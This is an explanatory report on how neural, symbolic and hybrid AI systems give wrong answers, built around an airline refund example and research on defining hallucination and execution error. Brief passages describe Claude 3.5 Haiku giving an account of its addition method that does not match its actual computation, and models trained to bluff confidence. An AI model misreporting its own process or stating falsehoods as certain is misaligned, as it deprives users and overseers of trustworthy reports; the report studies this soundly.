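# Hallucination and execution error in neural, symbolic and hybrid AI systems

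## What are neural, symbolic and hybrid systems, and how can each give a wrong answer?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a system produces without any sign of doubt. This is a working definition, as researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers. An execution error occurs when a system carries out a step wrongly, even though its procedure and inputs are correct. Most people associate hallucination with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and execution errors with conventional software.

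A neural system learns its behaviour from data and stores it in numerical weights. A symbolic system applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. Examples include rule bases, database queries and logic solvers. A hybrid system, also called neurosymbolic, combines neural and symbolic parts.

One small problem can be used to compare neural, symbolic and hybrid systems. An airline owes a refund if a flight leaves more than 3 hours late. A flight scheduled for 22:40 leaves at 02:05 the next morning. The delay is 1 hour 20 minutes before midnight plus 2 hours 5 minutes after it, or 3 hours 25 minutes in total, so the airline owes the refund. Working this out takes the rule, the two clock times, a subtraction across midnight and a comparison with the 3-hour limit.

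### How a language model produces an answer

A language model receives the passenger's question as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts them to numbers, runs those numbers through many layers of arithmetic with its weights, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the string and runs the calculation again, building the answer "Yes, the airline owes you a refund" one token at a time.

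Nowhere in the weights is there a line reading "3 hours" that a programmer could look up and correct. If the airline's rule appeared often enough in the training text, training will have shifted the weights so that "3 hours" is a likely continuation. If the passenger pastes the rule into the question, the calculation can draw on it from there. Either way the loop produces a next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts this at the root of hallucination, since training always calls for a guess at the next word. (Developers also train models to decline questions, but "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens that has to come out as the likely one.)

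Researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network computed the approximate sum, another worked out its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. They found neither a memorised table nor the method children learn at school, yet when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method, carrying the 1. So a model's written account of a procedure need not match the computation that gave the answer. The researchers warn that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

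A language model can chain a rule to a fact as well as look answers up. When a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the same researchers found an internal step representing Texas, and when they swapped in California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. But the model has no separate place where the rule is stored and can be inspected, and no fixed routine that applies it.

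### How a program or a solver does

In a conventional program, a person writes the routine. The refund routine might have two lines. The first subtracts the scheduled departure time from the actual one, and the second reports that the airline owes a refund if the result is more than 180 minutes. The computer runs those lines in order, and the same input gives the same output each time.

A solver is a more general tool. It takes formal statements and decides whether they can all be true together, or finds values that make them true. Here the statements would be:

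- refund if and only if delay > 180
- delay = 205

To check whether a refund follows, the solver adds the statement "no refund" and looks for a way to make all three statements true. There is none, because 205 is greater than 180, so the refund follows from the first two statements. A solver is sound if it derives only conclusions that follow from its premises.

Formal rules are useful because they cover cases nobody has listed. d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, gives the example of a rule that everything outside is normally wet when it rains. A system with that rule can apply it to an object that is new to it, without a stored list of wet things. Teaching computers rules of this kind was the main approach to AI in the 1980s.

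Somebody has to supply a symbolic system's rules and facts, which is difficult. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) names two old obstacles: almost no application has a complete formal description, and it is hard to assert anything about the world as categorically true. In the refund rule, for example, "leaves" could mean leaving the gate or leaving the ground.

### How a hybrid hands the problem over

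Solvers require formal input, but people write in ordinary language, so the most common kind of hybrid uses a language model as a translator. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how the model turns ordinary language into symbols and a solver or rule system does the deduction. An early example is Logic-LM, a 2023 system in which a language model writes the logical formulas and a symbolic program computes the solution from them.

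In the refund example, the model would translate the passenger's message and the airline's conditions into the two statements above, a step known as formalisation. The solver would derive "refund", and the model might then turn that result into a polite sentence. *Euclid-MCP* (2026), a current design of this type, moves the reasoning step from the language model to an engine for Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules.

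The label neurosymbolic covers more than this, and an article in Scientific American describes its definition as "blurry". *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design* (2025) separates unified systems from hybrids, which have distinct neural and symbolic components. Hybrids matter most here because the handover between their components can be examined. Some people disagree about whether a language model that runs Python code counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as one that calls a logic solver, and Belle and Marcus leave the question open. It makes little difference to the refund example, since in both cases the model writes something formal and a separate program executes it.

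### Five wrong answers to the refund question

Each of these systems can tell the passenger that no refund is due, and they can get there by quite different routes.

1. A language model outputs that the airline pays only after a delay of 5 hours. No such rule exists. The model gets the delay right, 3 hours 25 minutes, and the conclusion fits the made-up rule.
2. A language model has the 3-hour rule in front of it and restates it correctly, but works out the delay as 2 hours 25 minutes.
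3. A rule base contains a threshold of 4 hours, which was correct until the airline changed its conditions. The system computes 3 hours 25 minutes, compares it with 4 hours and reports that the airline owes nothing.
4. A program with the right rule subtracts the clock times without allowing for the change of date. 02:05 minus 22:40 gives minus 20 hours 35 minutes. Depending on how the programmer wrote it, the program then either stops with an error message or reports "not late".
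5. In a hybrid, the language model writes the inequality the wrong way round, so that the airline owes a refund only if the delay is *less* than 180 minutes. The solver receives this rule and a delay of 205 minutes, and correctly derives that there is no refund.

Apart from the error message, the passenger sees much the same thing every time. Somebody who has to repair the system needs to know which of the five happened, and for that the outward answer is not enough. (Deciding which of them deserve the name hallucination or execution error takes tests that come later.)

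### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

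In the program that ignores the date, the fault is the faulty line of code, the error is the value of minus 20 hours 35 minutes in memory, and the failure is the passenger going without a refund. (The phrase "execution error" uses "error" in its looser everyday sense, which is unfortunate but too well established to change.)

A fault need not cause an error. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until an input activates it. The subtraction bug does no harm when a flight leaves on its scheduled day. The old 4-hour threshold gives a wrong answer only for delays of more than 3 hours and up to 4, so a tester who tried delays of 1, 2, 5 and 6 hours would miss it. An error also need not cause a failure. If a language model miscalculates a delay as 3 hours 15 minutes, the passenger may still get the refund they are due.

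Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a system's service is correct by what the system is for, not by its written specification, because the specification may itself be wrong. By that standard, the rule base with the 4-hour threshold fails the passenger even though it follows its rules exactly.

Their account also covers systems made of several components. When one component fails, its bad output becomes an external fault for the next. In the hybrid system, the language model reverses the inequality during translation, which gives the solver a faulty input. The solver's deduction is sound, but the error still reaches the passenger.

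*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling other software. It calls a fault a "candidate cause", which is sensibly cautious. One can point to the line that contains the date bug, but the cause of the made-up 5-hour rule might lie in the training text, the weights or the random choice of a token, and usually one can only infer it.

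A fault can also occur long before its visible symptom. In 88 failed runs from one public collection, Wang and colleagues placed the fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom a further 67% of the run later. An AI model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues report no check by a second, human annotator. The model placed the start of the fault within one step of the human-labelled decisive mistake in 59% of runs, so the broad pattern is probably right even if individual labels are not.

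### Signalled and silent errors

The date bug produces the same wrong value, a delay of minus 20 hours 35 minutes, whether or not the program checks for negative delays. If the programmer added a check that rejects them, the program stops and displays a message. This is a signalled error, one that the program reports. Without the check, the program compares the delay with 3 hours, finds it smaller and reports "not late". This is a silent error, because the output looks normal.

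Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures, though they use "silent" only for a system that delivers nothing at all. They trace the signal to a detecting mechanism that somebody has to build, which can itself fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. A language model can also produce a signal, such as a sentence stating that it could not find the airline's conditions.

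When one system depends on another, an explicit error signal helps it notice failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke the tools that six language models were using on 24 multi-step tasks. Some faults produced an explicit error message, while others made the tool return a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. A 20 percent reduction would turn a delay of 205 minutes into 164, which is enough to lose the refund. The models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had broken nothing, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often the models detected the wrong values.

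Conventional software, with no neural network in it, can also return a wrong answer without an error message. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces that let one program request data from another. Eleven of the 15 answered at least one plausible mistake with a success code and a wrong result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, in one case 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter when its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Dip and colleagues chose the mistakes deliberately, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in daily use.

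### The belief under test

A common view is that neural systems hallucinate, while symbolic systems only malfunction. In an article for The Conversation, d'Avila Garcez argues that hallucination in language models is intractable, and that combining neural learning with formal rules "should create an AI that will never hallucinate". *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) likewise presents building sound symbolic reasoning into machine learning as the principled solution to a problem that has persisted since ChatGPT appeared. According to an article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, symbolic rules apply consistently over any number of steps in a procedure and so avoid the build-up of errors found in neural networks.

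Soundness is a real guarantee, and a language model's token loop provides nothing like it. But the guarantee covers only the step from premises to conclusion, and the errors in the 4-hour threshold and the reversed inequality both occurred before that step. *CPUNeSy* (2026), which describes another hybrid design, notes that software can force a model to output well-formed formulas when translating, but a well-formed formula may still assert an unsupported fact. Belle and Marcus regard hybrids as probably necessary for trustworthy AI and call the Logic-LM approach an effective countermeasure to "confabulations" (their preferred word for hallucinations), but they warn against treating hybrids as a "magic bullet".

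If the common view is right, the refund answers should divide by architecture, with the language model's two mistakes in one group and those of the rule base and the program in the other. The hybrid's place is less clear, because a neural part wrote the false rule and a symbolic part drew the false conclusion from it.

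## What counts as a hallucination?

Researchers have used "hallucination" to mean at least four different things, and whether hallucinations occur in only one kind of architecture depends on the definition.

### From mistranslation to falsehood

Computer vision researchers used "hallucination" to mean deliberately adding plausible detail to an image, for example to sharpen a blurred face. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the sense relevant to this report, in which a hallucination is a fault, to 2019 work on machine translation. Small changes to an input sentence could make a translation system produce unrelated text, which researchers called a hallucination.

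Researchers who studied automatic summaries adopted the word for any part of a summary that lacks support in the input document, even if that part is true. They came to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be checked against it. For example, if an airline's conditions promise a refund after 3 hours, a summary that gives 5 hours contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that the money arrives within a week, which is not in the conditions, that is an extrinsic hallucination, though it may well be true.

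This sense of "hallucination" requires a source text. Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, there was often no source text, and many researchers started to use the word for fluent text that is factually wrong. More recently, its use has spread to agents, where it can include actions such as clicking a button that is not on the page.

Researchers still use the older senses of "hallucination" alongside the newer ones. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers on text systems with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 36 define hallucination as any factual error, 32 as a confident or plausible error, 19 as unfaithfulness to a source, and 4 as inconsistency within a single response. So when a developer reports 40% fewer hallucinations, readers need to check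 the definition to know what has become rarer.

### False relative to a stated world

Liu and colleagues want to keep all these uses, but make researchers declare what they are measuring against. Their definition has four parts.

- The reference world, W, fixes what is true. Formally it is a triple (S, H, R): the possible states of the world, the possible histories of interaction, and rules for which states and histories can go together. In practice W might be a document, a database or a chess position. For the refund question it could be the airline's current conditions and its flight records.
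- The view, V(W, x), is the part of that world available for an input x. It is empty when a model has to answer from its weights alone.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree. It might rank the current conditions above an old web page that the passenger pasted in.
- The truth function, T(x, c), gives each claim c the value true, false or unknown, based on W and P.

Let C(y) be the set of separate claims that a user can see in an output y. The output contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

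Liu and colleagues open their paper with a case that shows why W and P matter. The prompt includes a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. When someone asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

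In the formal terms, these two researchers have chosen different worlds. If W is the passage and P ranks the passage above outside knowledge, the claim that Holmes has no address is false, so the reply contains a hallucination. (The claim that he is fictional is unknown.) If W is the real world and P ranks real-world facts above the passage, both claims are true and the reply contains no hallucination. The answer "221B Baker Street" would be correct in the first case and a hallucination in the second.

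Someone still has to decide what the claims are. For example, "No real address" contradicts the passage only if one reads the passage as giving a real address. Liu and colleagues accept that the test's designer makes this decision and also chooses the conflict policy.

They want "hallucination" to mean a wrong picture of the world, which better-calibrated confidence does not repair. They therefore exclude planning errors, where a model has the right picture but chooses a poor action, and incentive errors, where a model may have some internal sign of uncertainty but its training or prompt has pushed it to sound sure. In one of their examples, an agent has to click "Submit" on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. If it reports that it is clicking "Submit", that is a hallucination. If it described both buttons correctly and then clicked "Cancel", that would be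 a planning error. An agent trained to admit doubt might avoid the false report, but the payment would still not go through.

The formula correctly excludes planning errors, since an agent that describes the page correctly makes no false claim, but it fails to exclude incentive errors. T applies only to visible claims, so a false bluff counts as a hallucination just as much as a false claim that comes from a wrong internal picture. Liu and colleagues also write that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements, which is hard to reconcile with excluding incentive errors.

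The formula also has difficulty with unsupported claims. In another example, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, and gives it a population of two million. The claim about the capital is false because, according to a retrieved document, Freedonia has none. The population is unknown, so the claim about it does not count as a hallucination. The formula therefore excludes the older category of extrinsic hallucinations, unless the test's designer adds a rule that anything absent from the source is false.

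### Confident errors and the rewording test

Kim and colleagues propose a narrower definition, in which a hallucination is a confident incorrect response. They classify outputs such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure but maybe" separately, as expressions of uncertainty, because these warn the reader to check. They surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers, and 23 agreed that the two should be distinguished. Only 4 said that their own work had done so. The sample is small, but the respondents answered before they saw the proposed categories.

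"Confident" here describes wording. Kim and colleagues count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, regardless of the model's internal state. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, similarly use "confident wrong" for an incorrect answer stated without qualification. They separately ask the model to generate a confidence score from 0 to 100, but the score does not affect the label. If a model stated the made-up 5-hour rule flatly and then gave its confidence as 20, the answer would still be "confident wrong". Such cases may be uncommon, since Kim and colleagues found that models usually give their wrong answers high scores.

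Their second step is to split hallucinations with a re-elicitation test. A tester puts the same question in other words, with other instructions, and with other settings for how randomly the software picks tokens. The new versions add no hints, and the weights stay the same. If the original answer was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one version draws the correct answer.
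- *Expressed uncertainty*: no version draws the correct answer, but at least one draws an admission of uncertainty.
- *Confabulation*: every version draws a wrong answer with no admission of uncertainty.

Hallucinations include semantic illusions and confabulations, but not expressed uncertainty. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive, for example after brain damage. The hypothesis behind applying these terms to models is that in a semantic illusion the model has the relevant information but the wording fails to bring it out, whereas in a confabulation the information is missing or out of reach.

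Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar distinction in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They sampled six answers to each question from three small open models. If the right answer never appeared, they attributed the error to lack of knowledge. If it appeared all six times, they treated the answer as known, then changed the surrounding prompt to see whether the model still got it right.

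The models answered 4% to 24% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. Prompts that contained wrong answers to other questions caused the most errors, but milder changes also caused some. One model changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when the prompt included an instruction to be factual and precise and a single worked example.

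The split is useful because it predicts what will help. When Simhi and colleagues added a request for accuracy to the prompts, the models corrected between 9% and 51% of their errors on known questions, but at most 3.2% of those they had put down to lack of knowledge. (An instruction to be accurate therefore preceded some errors and repaired others, which suggests that almost any change of wording can tip an unstable answer.)

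The 2024 and 2026 tests use very different standards for knowledge. Simhi and colleagues require six correct answers out of six and set aside questions with mixed results, while Kim and colleagues require only one correct answer. In Kim and colleagues' data, the median semantic illusion drew a correct answer on only 17% of rewordings from one model and 13% from the other. At those rates, a model would almost never pass the stricter test. One success in 30 attempts is weak evidence that a model has the information, because it may have guessed correctly, especially if there are few plausible answers. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings did not give the answer away, but this does not rule out lucky guesses.

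The paper describes the labels as diagnostics, not fixed properties of a model. Adding more versions of a question can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. About ten rewordings were enough to give labels that mostly agreed with those from the full set of 30. The paper then uses the labels in a test of 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations.

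A more serious problem is that the label is assigned to the question, not to the answer somebody read. When the instructions asked only for an answer, Kim and colleagues labelled 36% of the errors as confabulation and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When they added one instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know", confabulation fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The answers to the original prompts had not changed, but many no longer counted as hallucinations because the model would have replied "I don't know" if invited to.

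The rule also errs in the other direction, by counting some responses as hallucinations when the model has stated nothing false. If a model first answers "I don't know" and then answers a reworded version of the question correctly, the label rules class this as a semantic illusion, and therefore as a hallucination. Both results fit poorly with the definition's purpose, which is to pick out errors that give the reader no warning.

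### The case against the word

Some researchers would rather drop the word "hallucination". Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". Belle and Marcus prefer "confabulation", but Kim and colleagues use that word only for errors that persist through every rewording, so it now has two meanings.

A more radical proposal, from the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), is to replace "hallucination" with "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They object that "hallucination" suggests misperception, though a language model perceives nothing, and malfunction, though a model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. Frankfurt's bullshitter also intends to hide this indifference, and a model may have no intentions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore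 distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. They argue that language models produce at least the soft kind. *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024) also applies Frankfurt's idea to chatbots, using statistical analysis of text.

In a reply, Fisher (2024) agrees with much of this but doubts that even the term "soft bullshit" applies so easily to models. If stones on a beach happen to form the word "hi", nobody has said anything, because stones have no intentions. A model without intentions would not be a speaker either, so it could not be indifferent to the truth. Fisher therefore drops the reference to a speaker and proposes that a system bullshits if it makes a statement in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether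 the statement is true.

In Fisher's sense of the word, language models can bullshit but need not. Fisher prompted ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it produced a detailed story. In November 2023, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. Fisher thought it seemed to have begun checking its possible outputs, but does not claim to know what caused the change. This is only one prompt, and further training could have made the second answer more probable than the first without adding any check. Whether a model bullshits in this sense depends on its internal workings, which cannot be determined from its output alone.

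Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that in higher education the bullshit label conflicts with the consensus on good teaching practice and undermines efforts to reduce harm. This practical objection is a reason to be careful with the label, but it does not show that the label is inaccurate.

A simpler drawback of "bullshit" is that it can't separate failures from correct answers. If a model is indifferent to truth, it is just as indifferent when its answer is right, so the word would cover the correct refund answer as well as the invented 5-hour rule. Liu and colleagues also think it is unrealistic to replace a word as well established as "hallucination", and they are probably right.

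### One refund answer under five definitions

The disagreements are easiest to see on a single output. Suppose a passenger asks a model when the airline owes a refund, without supplying any document. The model answers without hedging that the airline pays only after a delay of 5 hours, but the true limit is 3 hours. A tester then repeats and rewords the question many times. The model never gives the right answer, but once it replies that it does not know.

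| Definition | Is the 5-hour answer a hallucination? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful to a source | No verdict | There is no source to compare it with |
| Any factual error | Yes | The limit is 3 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, if the reference world is the airline's current conditions | The claim is false in that world |
| Simhi and colleagues | Yes, from lack of knowledge | The right answer never appears |
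| Kim and colleagues, label rules | No, expressed uncertainty | One rewording drew "I don't know" |

Under the working definition, the answer the passenger reads is a hallucination. A later admission of ignorance does not change this, because the definition applies to that answer. The definition also counts as hallucinations the unsupported claims that the formula of Liu and colleagues leaves as unknown.

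None of these definitions separates a wrong fact from a wrong calculation. The model that is given the 3-hour rule but miscalculates the delay as 2 hours 25 minutes also makes a false claim without any sign of doubt. Under these definitions, that claim is as much a hallucination as the 5-hour rule. Telling the two errors apart requires looking at how the model arrived at each claim.

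## What counts as an execution error, and how can it be told from a hallucination?

Psychologists who study human error distinguish unintended actions from intended actions that follow a bad plan. AI researchers have arrived at much the same distinction, which is a good starting point for defining an execution error.

### Slips and mistakes

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 everyday errors and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. One person who had recently been playing cards counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King." Another meant to throw a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet, which was in a different room. In both cases the intention was right. Norman took intentions as given and set aside errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems.

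The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course quotes the psychologist James Reason's 1990 definitions. Slips and lapses are failures in carrying out or remembering a sequence of actions, while mistakes are failures in choosing an objective or the means of reaching it.

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's later book *The Human Contribution*, gives medical examples. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who does not adjust the dose because they do not know they need to. In all three cases the patient could receive too much of the drug, so the outcome alone does not show which kind of error occurred.

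Under Reason's definitions, one act can also contain both a slip and a mistake. An error in carrying out a plan is a slip "regardless of whether or not the plan" was adequate, and choosing a bad plan is a mistake even if the plan is carried out correctly. A doctor could make a mistake by choosing the wrong formula, then a slip by misplacing the decimal point in the result.

Mistakes tend to be harder to notice than slips. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason points out that it is not always obvious what the ideal plan would have been, so people may disagree about whether there was a mistake at all. A slip can be checked by comparing the action with the intention, but the comparison has to be made at the right level. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror, said "window" instead, and kept repeating the request without noticing. Norman attributes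 this to the driver checking whether "window" came out properly, but not whether it was the right word.

### From intentions to procedures

Norman's later paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* applies the idea to people using computers, and defines a slip as an error in which the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it. An AI system may have no intentions, and the obvious substitute is a procedure, meaning the steps the system is supposed to carry out.

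*SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on combining language models with solvers, divides problem-solving into three parts. Parsing turns the question into a formal description, planning chooses the steps that lead from the description to the answer, and execution carries them out. When a language model reasons in ordinary language, it does all three. If it writes a program for a computer to run, it does the parsing and planning, and the computer does the execution. In SATLM, the model does only the parsing, and a solver does the planning and execution.

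Ye and colleagues illustrate parsing, planning and execution with a word problem about how much three people, Alex, Stan and Adelwolfe, have caught. Representing "5 more than Stan" as X + 5 is parsing, choosing to combine like terms is planning, and writing down 5X = 334 is execution. The language model's final answer is wrong, and Ye and colleagues mark the error in the parsing. The model also wrote 4X − 13, where X should have stood for Adelwolfe's catch, but it had already used X for Stan's. Someone who saw only the final answer could easily have blamed the arithmetic.

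Ye and colleagues separated planning errors from execution errors by looking at problems that the model got wrong when it reasoned in words, but that a solver answered correctly from the model's formal description. Because the solver succeeded, the description must have been good enough. They labelled a failure a planning error if the chain of reasoning was wrong, and an execution error if the chain was right but contained a wrong computation.

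Forty failures from each of three problem sets were sorted by hand. Planning errors made up 72.5% of failures on problems that required systems of equations. Execution errors made up 57.5% on a broader set of school mathematics problems and 52.5% on a third set. The samples are small and the model is long out of date, but the results show that the balance between planning and execution errors depends heavily on the kind of problem.

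Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, add knowledge to the scheme. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, execution as carrying out those steps, and knowledge as information about the steps and how to combine them. In their example of an agent booking a flight, the plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. Execution means looking up each piece of information and combining it with what the agent has already found.

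They then designed a task in which the model receives both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "table" is worth 31 and "river" is worth −12, the total after both words should be 19. A model that reports 20 has not lacked a fact or chosen a bad strategy, so the error must lie in the execution. (Models do make such errors, increasingly often as the task gets longer.)

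Sinha and colleagues also measure whether each step is correct given the previous total, even when that total was wrong. If the model has wrongly output 20 and the next word is worth 5, an output of 25 is still the wrong total, but the step is correct. An execution error belongs to the step where it happened, and later steps can inherit the wrong value without containing a new error.

This definition is harder to apply when nobody has supplied the plan. A model's account of the procedure it used may be unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition after computing the sum in another way. Even in the dictionary task, the researchers know which steps the model was supposed to carry out, but not which steps it performed internally.

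### The perfect debugger

Code is easier to examine, since anybody can read what a model has written. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish code errors from code hallucinations. A code error is a defect in a program that is otherwise grounded, meaning that the task is solvable and the algorithms and functions the code refers to exist. In a code hallucination, the model introduces something that does not exist or a claim that cannot be true. As a practical test, they imagine a perfect debugger. If it could repair the code without changing its grounding, the code contains an error. Otherwise, the code contains a hallucination.

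One of their examples is quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. It picks one item as a pivot, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and repeats the process on each side. Suppose the pivot is 4 and the other items are 3, 5 and 1, but the loop has the wrong bound and stops one item early. The program never compares the 1 with the pivot, so the 1 can end up on the wrong side. This is a code error, since a debugger would correct the bound and the program would still be quicksort.

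Another example from Dasu and colleagues is a program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist. Fixing the rest of the program will not make this import work. A debugger would have to replace the module with something real, which changes what the code is grounded in, so this is a hallucination. Dasu and colleagues also classify as a hallucination code that claims to implement "Jordan-Perron breakthrough factoring", an invented method for factoring numbers quickly.

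A borderline case is code that uses a real function for the wrong purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet some reading of the requirement, and a hallucination if the model's output describes the function as doing something it does not do.

In Python's standard date library, subtracting one date and time from another gives a duration with an attribute called `seconds`, which leaves out whole days. For the delay of 3 hours 25 minutes it correctly gives 12,300 seconds, but for a delay of 25 hours it gives 3,600 seconds, or one hour, and the passenger loses the refund. A refund program that uses `seconds` works for any delay shorter than a day, so by this rule it contains an error. If the model adds a comment stating that `seconds` includes whole days, the program contains a hallucination, even though its computation is unchanged.

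The debugger test also depends on what we think the code should be grounded in. Dasu and colleagues say a hallucination may contain a plausible but wrong constant. But a wrong loop bound can also be a wrong constant, and a debugger could repair either by changing one number. Suppose a model writes a refund program with a limit of 300 minutes instead of 180. Correcting the quicksort bound requires only knowing how quicksort works, but correcting the refund limit requires knowing the airline's conditions. The test therefore needs something like the reference world in Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination, because somebody has to decide what the program should be faithful to before asking whether a repair would change it.

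Ordinary programming tests are not enough to distinguish execution errors from hallucinations, because a bug and a fabrication can both make a test fail. Dasu and colleagues therefore built their benchmark around 270 requests that models should not simply carry out as worded, most of which ask for things that do not exist or cannot be done. If no correct program is possible, any attempt to write one is ungrounded.

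Their use of "hallucination" is broader than this report's working definition. If a model warns that a package may not exist and then writes code that uses it anyway, they count the response as a hallucination despite the warning. They also count responses in which the model uses its whole output budget on reasoning and never gives an answer, although such responses give the user no claim that could be false.

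### Why confidence and visibility do not separate them

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes from hallucinations in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*. They define a mistake as a general error in syntax, logic or factual recall, which may come from ambiguous input or insufficient learning. They define a hallucination as fluent but factually incorrect output without support in the input or underlying knowledge. A model's confidence, they add, may be low when it makes a mistake but is often high when it hallucinates. They also say that mistakes are relatively easy to spot and that hallucinations do more harm.

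Their example of a mistake is `pritn("Hello")` instead of `print("Hello")`, and their example of a hallucination is a call to `calculateSquareRoot()` when the library has no such function. The difference is intuitively clear, since `pritn` misspells a real function and `calculateSquareRoot()` is invented. But Python stops with an error message in both cases, so the hallucination here is no harder to detect than the mistake.

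The comparison of harm is not reliable either. A misplaced decimal point is a mistake in Gao and colleagues' sense, and on a prescription it could kill someone. Their definitions also overlap, because a model that wrongly recalls the airline's limit as 5 hours has both made an error of factual recall and produced a fluent falsehood. At best, the entries on confidence, detection and harm describe what is typical and cannot be used to decide individual cases.

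The vocabulary also causes confusion. Gao and colleagues call `pritn` a "mistake", but Reason and Norman would call it a slip, and Reason's definition of "mistake" excludes slips.

### One output can be both

Hallucination depends on what an output claims, and execution error depends on the process that produced it. A single output can therefore involve both, much as a single human act can contain both a slip and a mistake.

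Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a case where an execution error is hard to tell from a hallucination. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and told it to give just the number if it knew. The correct answer is 1, but in ten independent trials the model answered 2 or 3. Two other systems did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

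Kalai and colleagues use this as an example of an intrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the prompt. They treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error, so their analysis covers both a wrong letter count and an invented birthday. The model's answer is also a hallucination under the working definition, because it is false and unhedged.

There is a good argument for calling miscounting the letters in DEEPSEEK an execution error too, because the word is in the prompt and counting letters is a simple procedure. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word, checks each letter in turn and reliably gets the count right. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this helps because models receive the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as eight separate letters. They attribute the miscount to a poor model for the task,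 and an error about an unknown birthday to a missing fact.

However, DeepSeek-V3 gave only a number, so nobody can see which step went wrong, or whether there were any steps. At least three explanations fit the answer "2":

- The model had the right letters and counted them wrongly, which would be an execution error.
- It counted properly but had the wrong letters for one of the tokens, in which case the fault lay in the information it was counting from.
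- It did not count at all and produced a number that seemed likely, in which case no counting step went wrong because there was none.

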